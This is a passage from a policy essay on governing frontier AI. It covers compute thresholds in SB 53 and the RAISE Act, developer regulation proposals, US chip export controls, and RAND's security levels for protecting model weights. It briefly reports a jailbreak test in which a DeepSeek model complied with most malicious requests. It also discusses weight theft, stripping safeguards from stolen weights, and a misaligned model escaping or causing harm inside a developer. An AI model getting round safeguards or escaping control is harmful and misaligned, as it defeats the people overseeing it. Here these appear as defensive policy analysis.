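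Even defenders of thresholds concede that the link between compute and risk is loose. Heim and Koessler describe it as a chain in which compute correlates with loss (the model's error when it predicts text), loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.9, and nothing else connected the two ends, compute would correlate with risk at only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The 0.9 is invented, and the real figures could be much lower. Risk also depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. The computer scientist Sara Hooker is more sceptical. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and thinks regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will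 appear at which scale.

Better algorithms undermine the assumption that a given amount of compute will keep producing the same capability. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, as in the earlier example, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need barely more than the EU's threshold in 2026 and less than the threshold by 2027.

More and more models exceed compute thresholds because developers keep spending more and chips keep getting cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A fixed threshold therefore increasingly covers ordinary models from companies well behind the frontier, while missing small models that can do what only large ones used to do.

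It is hard to say whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower it, and the growing number of smaller companies above it as a reason to raise it. A cost floor like SB 1047's $100 million allows more compute as computation gets cheaper, which makes efficient models harder to catch. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million in 2024, so $100 million would have bought around 1.4 × 10^26. They also cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years. After one doubling, $100 million would buy around 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

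*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, contrasts compute thresholds with American bank regulation, which gets stricter as banks grow. Banks want to grow anyway, whereas compute is a cost that developers would try to reduce even if no law existed. That is true, but it doesn't make deliberate evasion any easier. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same algorithms gets a worse model.

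The assumption that training compute accounts for most of a model's capability has aged badly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The official count for the invented model could thus rise by 1 percent while its abilities rose to those of a model trained with at least

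5 × 3.6 × 10^25 = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and both SB 53 and a recital of the EU AI Act count later training toward the compute threshold. This is an improvement, but it doesn't help much when a little extra compute brings a large gain in capability.

Neither law counts inference compute, which a model uses when it answers a question. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could match one above it if given enough inference compute. But a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use the model as well as how the developer built it, and a developer can't know before training how people will use it.

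In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" and can come close to its performance with far less compute. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that California may have to count the teacher's compute too, because otherwise a company could train a very large model and release a small copy that SB 53 doesn't cover. This loophole is limited, because training the teacher already makes the company a frontier developer, and if the company is large it needs a safety framework for the teacher. Outsiders who distil another company's model are a bigger problem, since they may never have trained a model above the compute threshold.

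Counting inherited compute also has odd results. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba gives away. Curl notes that if Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not know this, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it had used.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these problems but still support thresholds because they would use them only to select models for closer scrutiny. Tests of those models' capabilities would then determine which precautions the developer must take. They argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. Regulators in other fields work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full risk assessment,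 and the EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Capability tests track risk better than FLOP counts do, but a regulator can't use them as the first filter because someone must first decide which models to test.

By this standard, 10^26 suits SB 53 quite well, since the law mostly requires developers to write things down and publish them. None of the enacted laws treats every model below the threshold as safe and every model above it as dangerous, so they avoid the most serious form of Hooker's objections. The objections still matter when a threshold is used as a filter, because a risky model that falls below it is never examined more closely.

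Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* offers a partial answer. New dangers should appear first in the largest models, so a regulator can test every model above the threshold and raise the threshold if nothing alarming turns up. This argument still works when algorithms improve, because the leading developers apply better algorithms to the biggest clusters too, and the regulator would see a new capability in their models before smaller companies could reproduce it cheaply. The argument is weaker for gains from reinforcement learning and inference, which a developer can get without the largest pre-training run. Testing the largest models also gives the regulator only a warning, with no control over the smaller companies that later reproduce the capability.

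The technical objections seem much stronger against a fixed number than against thresholds in general, so it matters a lot who can change the number. The European Commission can do it without a new law. In New York, the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In California, only the legislature can change the number. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check this.

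Another option, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers, is a threshold that rises automatically with the largest training run so far. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would catch roughly 15 new models a year through 2028, instead of a rapidly growing number. But it would do poorly on the Californian criteria, because a company can't tell whether its model meets the threshold when a rival keeps the size of the largest run secret.

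### Covering companies instead of models

A law can also avoid much of this by applying to companies based on their size. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) argues that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. AI products now combine several models with other software, and their capabilities depend partly on that software and on the computing power used to run them. Rules for the whole company would cover the models, software and computing power, and would still apply if the company used a more efficient algorithm.

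In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency framework as a template for state, federal or international law, under which the largest developers would publish their safety practices. The framework mentioned computing power as one possible test of who counts as large, but the figures it suggested were financial, at about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. New York also turned to a financial test when it amended the RAISE Act, replacing a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

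A revenue threshold is easy to audit but misses companies that have not sold anything yet. A laboratory that spent $3 billion of its investors' money in a year and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but had no customers, would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. A test based on research spending would catch it. Judged by revenue alone, Airbnb would also look like a large AI company, so Curl proposes covering only companies with a substantial business in developing AI. Which companies to cover is still undecided a year after SB 53 passed, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists it among the choices that California still has to make.

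### Anthropic's testing proposal of June 2026

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer that builds models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The laboratory without customers would be covered because of its spending. Airbnb would not be covered unless its own AI revenue or spending were large enough. The hypothetical model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, falls below the other American thresholds but would exceed this one, and its developer would be covered if it met one of the financial tests. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute and that a capability threshold may make sense later. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

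The duties are much heavier than those in SB 53. Developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Within six months of enactment, each would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would get access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted version of its latest risk report. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement about how large the risks are.

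In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a more detailed law might have missed them. He thinks that reason no longer applies. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to CSIS. He now wants an AI regulator like the one for aviation, with the power to block or reverse a model's release.

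Anthropic is less definite about how that power should work and gives several options. In one version, an agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go through the courts, or forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. The second limit would make the agency rely heavily on the evaluators, and Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist yet.

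OpenAI's federal blueprint, published eight days earlier, would give the government no such power. Mowshowitz reports that it would also override state laws on the same risks, while Anthropic would accept an override only in exchange for a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI specifies the override much more fully than it defines the thresholds.

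Compute is secondary in Anthropic's plan by the test from the opening section. Without the 10^25 threshold, the financial criteria would still cover nearly all the same companies, and the evaluators' findings would still determine what happened to their models. The plan's larger gap is in its treatment of unreleased models. Developers would have to report on the risks of using these models internally, but most of the remedies concern deployment, and Anthropic does not say clearly whether the agency could stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

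## Export controls: limiting rivals' compute rather than one's own

The laws in the previous section apply to companies that build or sell models where the law is in force. Export controls limit the compute of developers somewhere else. The US uses them to restrict how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get, while American companies may buy as many as they can afford. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked the White House for tighter controls and, in the same document, for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. At 25 megawatts for every 20,000 H100 chips, the figure from the opening section, that would run

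(5 × 10^10 ÷ 2.5 × 10^7) × 20,000 = 4 × 10^7

or 40 million chips, not counting cooling.

### What the US restricts

In October 2022, the US government began requiring licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there depend on American technology.

US regulators have found it hard to define an advanced chip. The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. NVIDIA's H100 exceeded both limits, so NVIDIA made the H800 for China, with slower links and nearly the same arithmetic speed. The government changed the definition in October 2023 to cover the H800 as well. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which does far less arithmetic per second but has plenty of fast memory. Amodei explained in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025)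 that the H20 is less efficient for training and more efficient for producing text. Efficient text production is useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes huge numbers of answers and is rewarded for the good ones. A control based on arithmetic speed therefore understates what such a chip can do, much as a training-compute threshold understates what a model can do when it thinks for a long time.

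Chips can also reach China through other countries. The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, therefore covered the whole world in three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips freely, according to Fortune (2025). Most other countries, including Poland and Israel, were in a middle tier with capped imports. China and other adversaries faced strict controls. Middle-tier orders for fewer than 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, needed no licence and did not count toward the cap, so thirty buyers placing one order each could have bought about 50,000 chips without any review.

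The rule never took effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it and not enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). The administration also changed its mind about sales to China. It stopped exports of the H20 in April, but by August it had agreed to let NVIDIA and AMD sell such chips there in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By late 2026 it was also licensing the H200, case by case. The H200 does several times as much arithmetic per second as the H20, a chip Anthropic had wanted banned.

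Congress is close to tightening the rules again. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies that produce chip-making machines, such as the Netherlands, to match American controls. The bills were not yet law by 5 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

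The third bill, the Chip Security Act, targets smuggling. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have some way to show whether anyone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the version that a House committee passed in March, points out that the department could choose among several methods, such as location checks over the network or "periodic" audits. The audits could be announced in advance, so a smuggler could move the chips back before the auditors arrived.

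### What the developers asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy. The large developers that discussed chips mostly agreed that China should not have the best ones. They disagreed about how many other countries should be able to buy them.

OpenAI wanted the caps removed. Lehane (2025), writing for the company, proposed keeping three tiers but opening the top one to any country that committed to using AI in ways that give its citizens more freedom. Only countries with a record of letting chips leak to China would remain in the middle tier. Controls on China would stay, and the government could extend them to chips for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning. Lehane presented much of this as a strategy for selling to the whole world except China and its few allies. OpenAI also wanted data centres abroad, and two months later it announced a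 very large one in the United Arab Emirates, which the diffusion rule had put in the middle tier.

Anthropic asked for nearly the opposite. Its March submission recommended banning the H20, lowering the 1,700-chip limit, and increasing funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the US before they could host more than 50,000 American chips. In April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) defended the caps on the grounds that they would give companies a reason to build data centres in the US. It also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments.

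In its submission to the White House, Google (2025) supported "balanced" controls but complained that the diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google designs its own AI chips and rents out computing power around the world, so a cap on a country's chips would also limit Google's business there. Google still agreed with Anthropic that the enforcement bureau needed more resources.

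Microsoft had the same interest and stated it more bluntly. Its February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*, called for an end to the caps and to second-tier status for friendly countries. The post listed nine of them, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, where Microsoft and other American companies have significant data centres, and argued that customers there would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. Microsoft wanted to keep the rule's security standards for data centres. It had said in January that it felt "confident" about complying, according to SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules as part of Trump's 'AI Action Plan'*, so the cost of compliance was probably not its main worry.

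Meta, which gives its models away, was more worried about export controls on models than on chips. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's warning that restricting the export of open models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. Anthropic's submission, by contrast, asked for export restrictions on some model weights.

Each company's position fits its business fairly well. Anthropic rents its chips, mostly from Amazon and Google, and sells access to its models, so it had no chip or cloud sales to lose, and the controls hold back its competitors. That is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong, and Anthropic took a position that one of its main suppliers disliked. None of these companies proposed limiting compute in the US. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all asked the government to make it easier to power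 more data centres there.

### Anthropic's case for a lead

Amodei had already called for stronger export controls when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek said that training R1's base model had cost about $6 million. Many people concluded that the controls had failed.

Amodei replied that DeepSeek was on trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged DeepSeek's base model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. He argued that falling costs would not reduce demand for chips, because companies spend whatever they save on training smarter models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and probably to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both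 it and the US would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the US and its allies would have them, and they might use them to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

Amodei's essay is about power and barely mentions safety. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) connects the two and describes two possible futures. In one, the US closes the loopholes in its export controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. China does not match a new American model until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set the rules. In the other, the loopholes stay open, Chinese models trail by a few months, and cheap Chinese systems spread around the world.

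The safety argument is about the close race in the second scenario. If American and Chinese companies are nearly level, Anthropic expects them to release models sooner and test them less, and expects governments to hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argues that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, applied a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are reasonable grounds for worrying about misuse, but they are weak evidence of whether either country's developers could align a much more capable system.

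In June, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend each other and reject the use of AI for repression. Other countries could join if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. He called the MATCH and Overwatch bills a good first step.

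Compute is still secondary in Anthropic's plan for making its own models safe, which does not depend on export controls. Export controls are, however, the main tool in its plan for dealing with China.

The argument for export controls is that they keep China behind, that being ahead gives American developers time, and that the developers will spend that time on safety.

### How far behind the controls keep China

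In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's model was seven to ten months behind American models. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. The lead had therefore not clearly grown. Anthropic nevertheless calls the export controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small gap to loopholes in the controls and to Chinese laboratories' distillation of American models.

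There is good evidence for the loopholes. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At $40 million for 1,700 H100s, or about $23,500 each, that sum would buy

2.5 × 10^9 ÷ 23,500 ≈ 106,000 chips

The true number is probably lower, since servers contain other expensive parts. Amodei had predicted something like this. He thought China could hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, so smuggling could equip a strong laboratory without providing the millions of chips he was worried about.

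Renting may be the larger loophole. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres, on chips they could not import. This is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips, not remote use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend them to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

This explanation of the gap fits almost any result, because a two-year lag could be credited to the controls just as the current lag of a few months is blamed on loopholes. It is more informative to ask whether Chinese companies are short of chips, and they seem to be. Anthropic cites executives who name compute as their main constraint, including one who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". It also cites an analysis that puts the total processing performance of the chips produced by Huawei,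 China's leading chip designer, at 4 percent of NVIDIA's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic chose this evidence, and executives who want more chips have a reason to complain. Still, the evidence is consistent, and the controls probably do reduce how much compute Chinese developers have.

It is less clear how much the controls slow down rivals' models. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that they may speed up China's progress by making its engineers use chips more efficiently. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the White House that the controls hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress", according to Just Security. Anthropic responds that compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they need it to run experiments. Amodei adds that American companies can apply DeepSeek's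 efficiency tricks to larger clusters. Scarcity might well make Chinese engineers more inventive and still leave them behind, provided American companies can learn what they invent.

A rough calculation shows how much time a shortage of chips could buy. Anthropic cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. Suppose both sides use the same algorithms. Chinese developers could then match today's American models once their effective compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) had grown 11 times. If only the algorithms improved, at Amodei's four times a year, this would take

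ln 11 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years

or about 21 months, which is inside Anthropic's range of 12 to 24. But China's stock of chips would grow too. If effective compute grew 16 times a year (an invented figure), it would take

ln 11 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 0.9 years

or about 10 months. The same advantage in chips is worth less time when AI progresses faster, and Anthropic expects progress to be very fast. It would reply that the advantage will not stay the same, since the side with more compute will also discover better algorithms, especially once AI does much of the research. That could happen, but only if the leading companies manage to keep their discoveries secret.

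### Who gets the time and how they use it

By slowing China, export controls give the American industry as a whole more time, but no single company can safely use that time to slow down unless a law or an agreement restrains the others too. In Anthropic's better scenario, the few laboratories at the frontier are all in the US. If one slows down to do more safety work, another can overtake it, however far behind China is. Altman's remark that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for an agreement would still apply in that scenario.

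This suggests a better version of the argument, in which export controls help safety mainly by making it politically easier to regulate American developers. People who oppose safety laws in the US often warn that China would get ahead. OpenAI did so in its March 2025 submission, when it asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws and described the American lead as narrow and shrinking. A two-year lead would make that objection much weaker. On this view, export controls achieve little if Congress never regulates American developers.

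A lead also shrinks as a country uses it. Suppose the US is 18 months ahead and cuts its speed in half while China continues at full speed. China then gains half a month every month and catches up after

18 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 36 months

At half speed, American developers would use up a four-month lead in eight months. Three years at half speed would be a very valuable opportunity for safety research, but by the end the US would have lost its lead, along with the military advantage and influence over global rules that Anthropic also wants from it. The US could use part of the lead and keep the rest, but Anthropic doesn't say how much it would use. In Anthropic's better scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, so American developers have not given up any of it by slowing down.

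Anthropic's cautious release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best example so far of a developer using its lead for safety. The model's ability to find software vulnerabilities would also be useful to attackers, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, to let them repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic is right that this would have gone worse if a less careful developer had built such a model first. But the restricted release only delayed access to a finished model, and nobody had to slow work on the next one.

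There is very little evidence that leaders have slowed development itself. *2028* calls 2026 a "breakaway opportunity" for American AI and urges democracies to adopt AI faster, but it does not say how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down. Altman made his promise at the UN in September, and Amodei proposed steps for pacing in November, both while the lead was still measured in months. That is encouraging, but it also suggests that slowing down does not require the one- to two-year lead Anthropic wants.

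### Chips as a bargaining tool

Export controls could also help the US reach an agreement with China. Chinese developers want American chips, so the US could offer some in return for safety commitments. Anthropic thinks talks with China would go best when the US is far ahead, and expects a large lead to give the US "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance.

Export controls give the US this kind of leverage only if it offers China something in return for concessions. If the US intends to stay as far ahead as it can whatever China does, China gains nothing by conceding. *2028* describes no step that China could take to get the chips. Amodei's coalition is open to new members in principle, but to join, the Chinese government would have to stop using AI for repression and so change how it rules the country. Belfield's scheme, which would sell chips to states that accept inspection,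 asks for much less and so has a better chance of being accepted. It would also give up part of the US lead, because buyers could still train models on the inspected chips.

The US government has not reserved this leverage for safety either. In 2025 it gave up some of the restrictions in exchange for a share of NVIDIA's and AMD's revenue. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping when the two met in September 2026. A fixed ban like the one in the Overwatch bill would stop a president from trading away the best chips for little in return, but it might also prevent a worthwhile trade. Offering the chips will achieve less as Chinese chips improve, though judging by the figures for Huawei, that is probably some years away.

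Critics reply that the controls intensify the race they are meant to help the US win. When American lawmakers moved in July to put the three bills into the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Amodei has also publicly expressed hope for a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage". A Chinese government that takes this seriously has good reason to spend more on its own chips and AI, and to suspect any inspector the US wants to send into its data centres. Anthropic answers, correctly, that China's chip programme is older than the controls, but the controls may still have strengthened China's drive for self-sufficiency.

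If China would race just as hard even if the US eased off, export controls do little harm to safety and gain at least some time. If China is partly reacting to the US, the controls add to the pressure on both sides and make it harder to agree on an inspection agency. The US could get some evidence of which is true by offering China a small number of chips in exchange for a specific commitment that the US can check, such as letting inspectors into the data centres that house the chips.

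## Protecting model weights instead of limiting compute

Export controls keep chips away from a rival, but a rival that steals a finished model needs far fewer of them. The weights hold the results of all the computation, data and research that went into training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, built its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on this point. At the time, the reported cost of training was $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of this kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with $78 million to spend on running a stolen copy could therefore generate at least

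(7.8 × 10^7 ÷ 0.005) × 1,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

That is slightly more text than the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model was trained on. The model's weights would also fit on a portable drive, since 400 billion weights at two bytes each take up 800 gigabytes.

Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests and ban customers who keep making them. Anyone who has the weights can remove most of the safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) points out. Developers' plans therefore treat security as a way to limit who has dangerous capabilities. The developer builds the model, sells supervised access to it and lets nobody else hold a copy. This arrangement doesn't limit how much compute the developer uses.

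### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
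| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

The number of layers matters because a state can keep trying. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one layer (an invented figure), and the layers fail independently. The chance of getting through four layers is 0.3^4, or about 0.8 percent. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

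1 − (1 − 0.3^4)^100 ≈ 0.56

With eight layers, the chance of getting through all of them is less than 1 percent. Real layers are not fully independent, because one trusted employee may be able to pass several of them. Some of RAND's experts therefore thought that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would let out roughly 25,000 tokens every second, but 800 gigabytes of weights would take about 93 days to copy out. Supporters thought such limits would barely affect legitimate use, while opponents thought they would seriously harm it and wouldn't work. A service with millions of users would need many rate-limited outlets, and each would have to be guarded.

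RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies, and some of the work could take years. Developers would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when using them to serve customers. Even this might not be enough, since some experts believed that no system could seriously hinder an operation that a top state made a priority. Others thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone. Because the experts disagreed so widely, the upper levels are better read as informed guesses than as tested standards.

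### How close developers are in 2026

Outsiders can't check this properly because companies keep the details of their defences secret, partly for good reason. The public evidence suggests that SL5 is still a research goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to specify what such a data centre would need, dates only from 2026. Anthropic reports that by April 2026 it had chosen and begun two "moonshot" projects, its term for ambitious security research.

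RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could now use proven technology to build very secure sites for running finished models. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a company that constantly changes its models and serves them to the public over the internet, and they would not protect a model during training.

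Developers also make ordinary security mistakes. In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files open to anyone with the web address, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The article doesn't mention any model weights among the files, so the incident is only weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its models.

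### What the developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published policies for managing severe risks. In the policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a model's capabilities determine how well the company must protect it. Compute had a small part in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The current policy instead requires reports every three to six months, and sooner for a much more capable model.

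Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. A model that gives substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks should have "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google concedes that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much, since society can adapt and defenders can use AI too. A model that has substantially accelerated AI research should have SL3. One that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams should have SL4, though Google stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

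Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also mentions SL4, but only as a recommendation to the industry for models that can replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that can automate AI research. On its own, Anthropic promises to maintain its present protections, called ASL-3, and to complete its security research projects. If it were clearly ahead of everyone else in building a model that automates research, it would delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained. It would also delay to match its competitors if all of them had strong protections.

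SL4 looks too low for a model that automates AI research. RAND defines SL4 as protection against a state's standard operations, but stealing such a model would surely be a top priority. Anthropic wants developers to show that even teams backed by top-tier states would gain little from theft, which sounds much more like SL5. Anthropic also allows for adjusting the level to the strongest plausible attacker. There may be little time to do so, because Altman and Pachocki expect AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and some of RAND's measures take years.

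The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is stricter on paper. It requires security controls for models with "High" capability and lists practices such as layered defences and independent audits. For "Critical" capability, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. But it says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

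Anthropic and Google have both weakened their earlier commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite no longer made this promise unconditionally, partly because Anthropic doubted that it could reach the higher levels of security alone. Google DeepMind said in its first framework that it would pause deployment or development, or add other precautions, if safeguards were not ready in time. The current framework lets Google continue if its security matches what others apply to similar models. If every company followed this rule, they could all stay equally insecure. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new 2+ level but notes that much still depends on Google's own judgement.

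In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. That probably puts ASL-3 between RAND's SL2 and SL3. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from someone finding a way around the safeguards than from theft. Theft does seem the less likely cause, but a thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model at once.

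### Security as a legal duty

One developer's security is worth much less if its competitors are careless. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a year (again invented). The chance that at least one model gets out is

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27 percent

If one company becomes perfectly secure, the figure falls only to 19 percent. It may not fall that far, because thieves would turn to the other two. If all three reduce their own risk to 1 percent, the figure falls to 3 percent. This is a good argument for a law, and explains why no company wants to be the only one paying for SL4.

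California's SB 53 already makes large developers disclose how they protect their weights, and Anthropic has published a framework that does so. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed an *Advanced AI Framework* that would go further. The developers it covers would have to maintain a security programme that protects weights, training systems and internal development from outsiders and insiders and is "scaled to the consequences of compromise". They would also have to test their defences regularly, tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they fixed them, and report any theft of weights within 15 days. Outside evaluators with sensitive access would need matching security. Amodei adds that companies should work with the government against major attackers, which fits RAND's view that companies can't reach SL5 alone.

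The proposal would hold every large American developer to a duty that Anthropic doesn't fully accept in its own policy, since its ASL-3 standard doesn't cover threats from sophisticated insiders. But the proposal doesn't specify a RAND security level, so someone would have to decide how much security is enough. It is also vague about penalties. The agency could fine a company for lying about its security or failing to report a theft, but the proposal doesn't list weak security as grounds for blocking a model's release.

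### Where security can stand in for a compute limit

To replace limits on compute, weight security would have to deal with the dangers that those limits address.

| Case | Weight security | Limit on compute |
|---|---|---|
| A state steals the weights | Covers it, if strong enough | Only limits how widely the thief can use them |
| A rival trains its own model | Does not cover it | Covers it while training needs many chips |
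| A rival distils the model through paid access | Does not cover it | Mostly misses it |
| A developer publishes the weights | Does not cover it | Helps only if it prevented the training |
| The developer's own model is misaligned | Can stop it from escaping, not from doing harm inside | Covers it if the cap is low enough |

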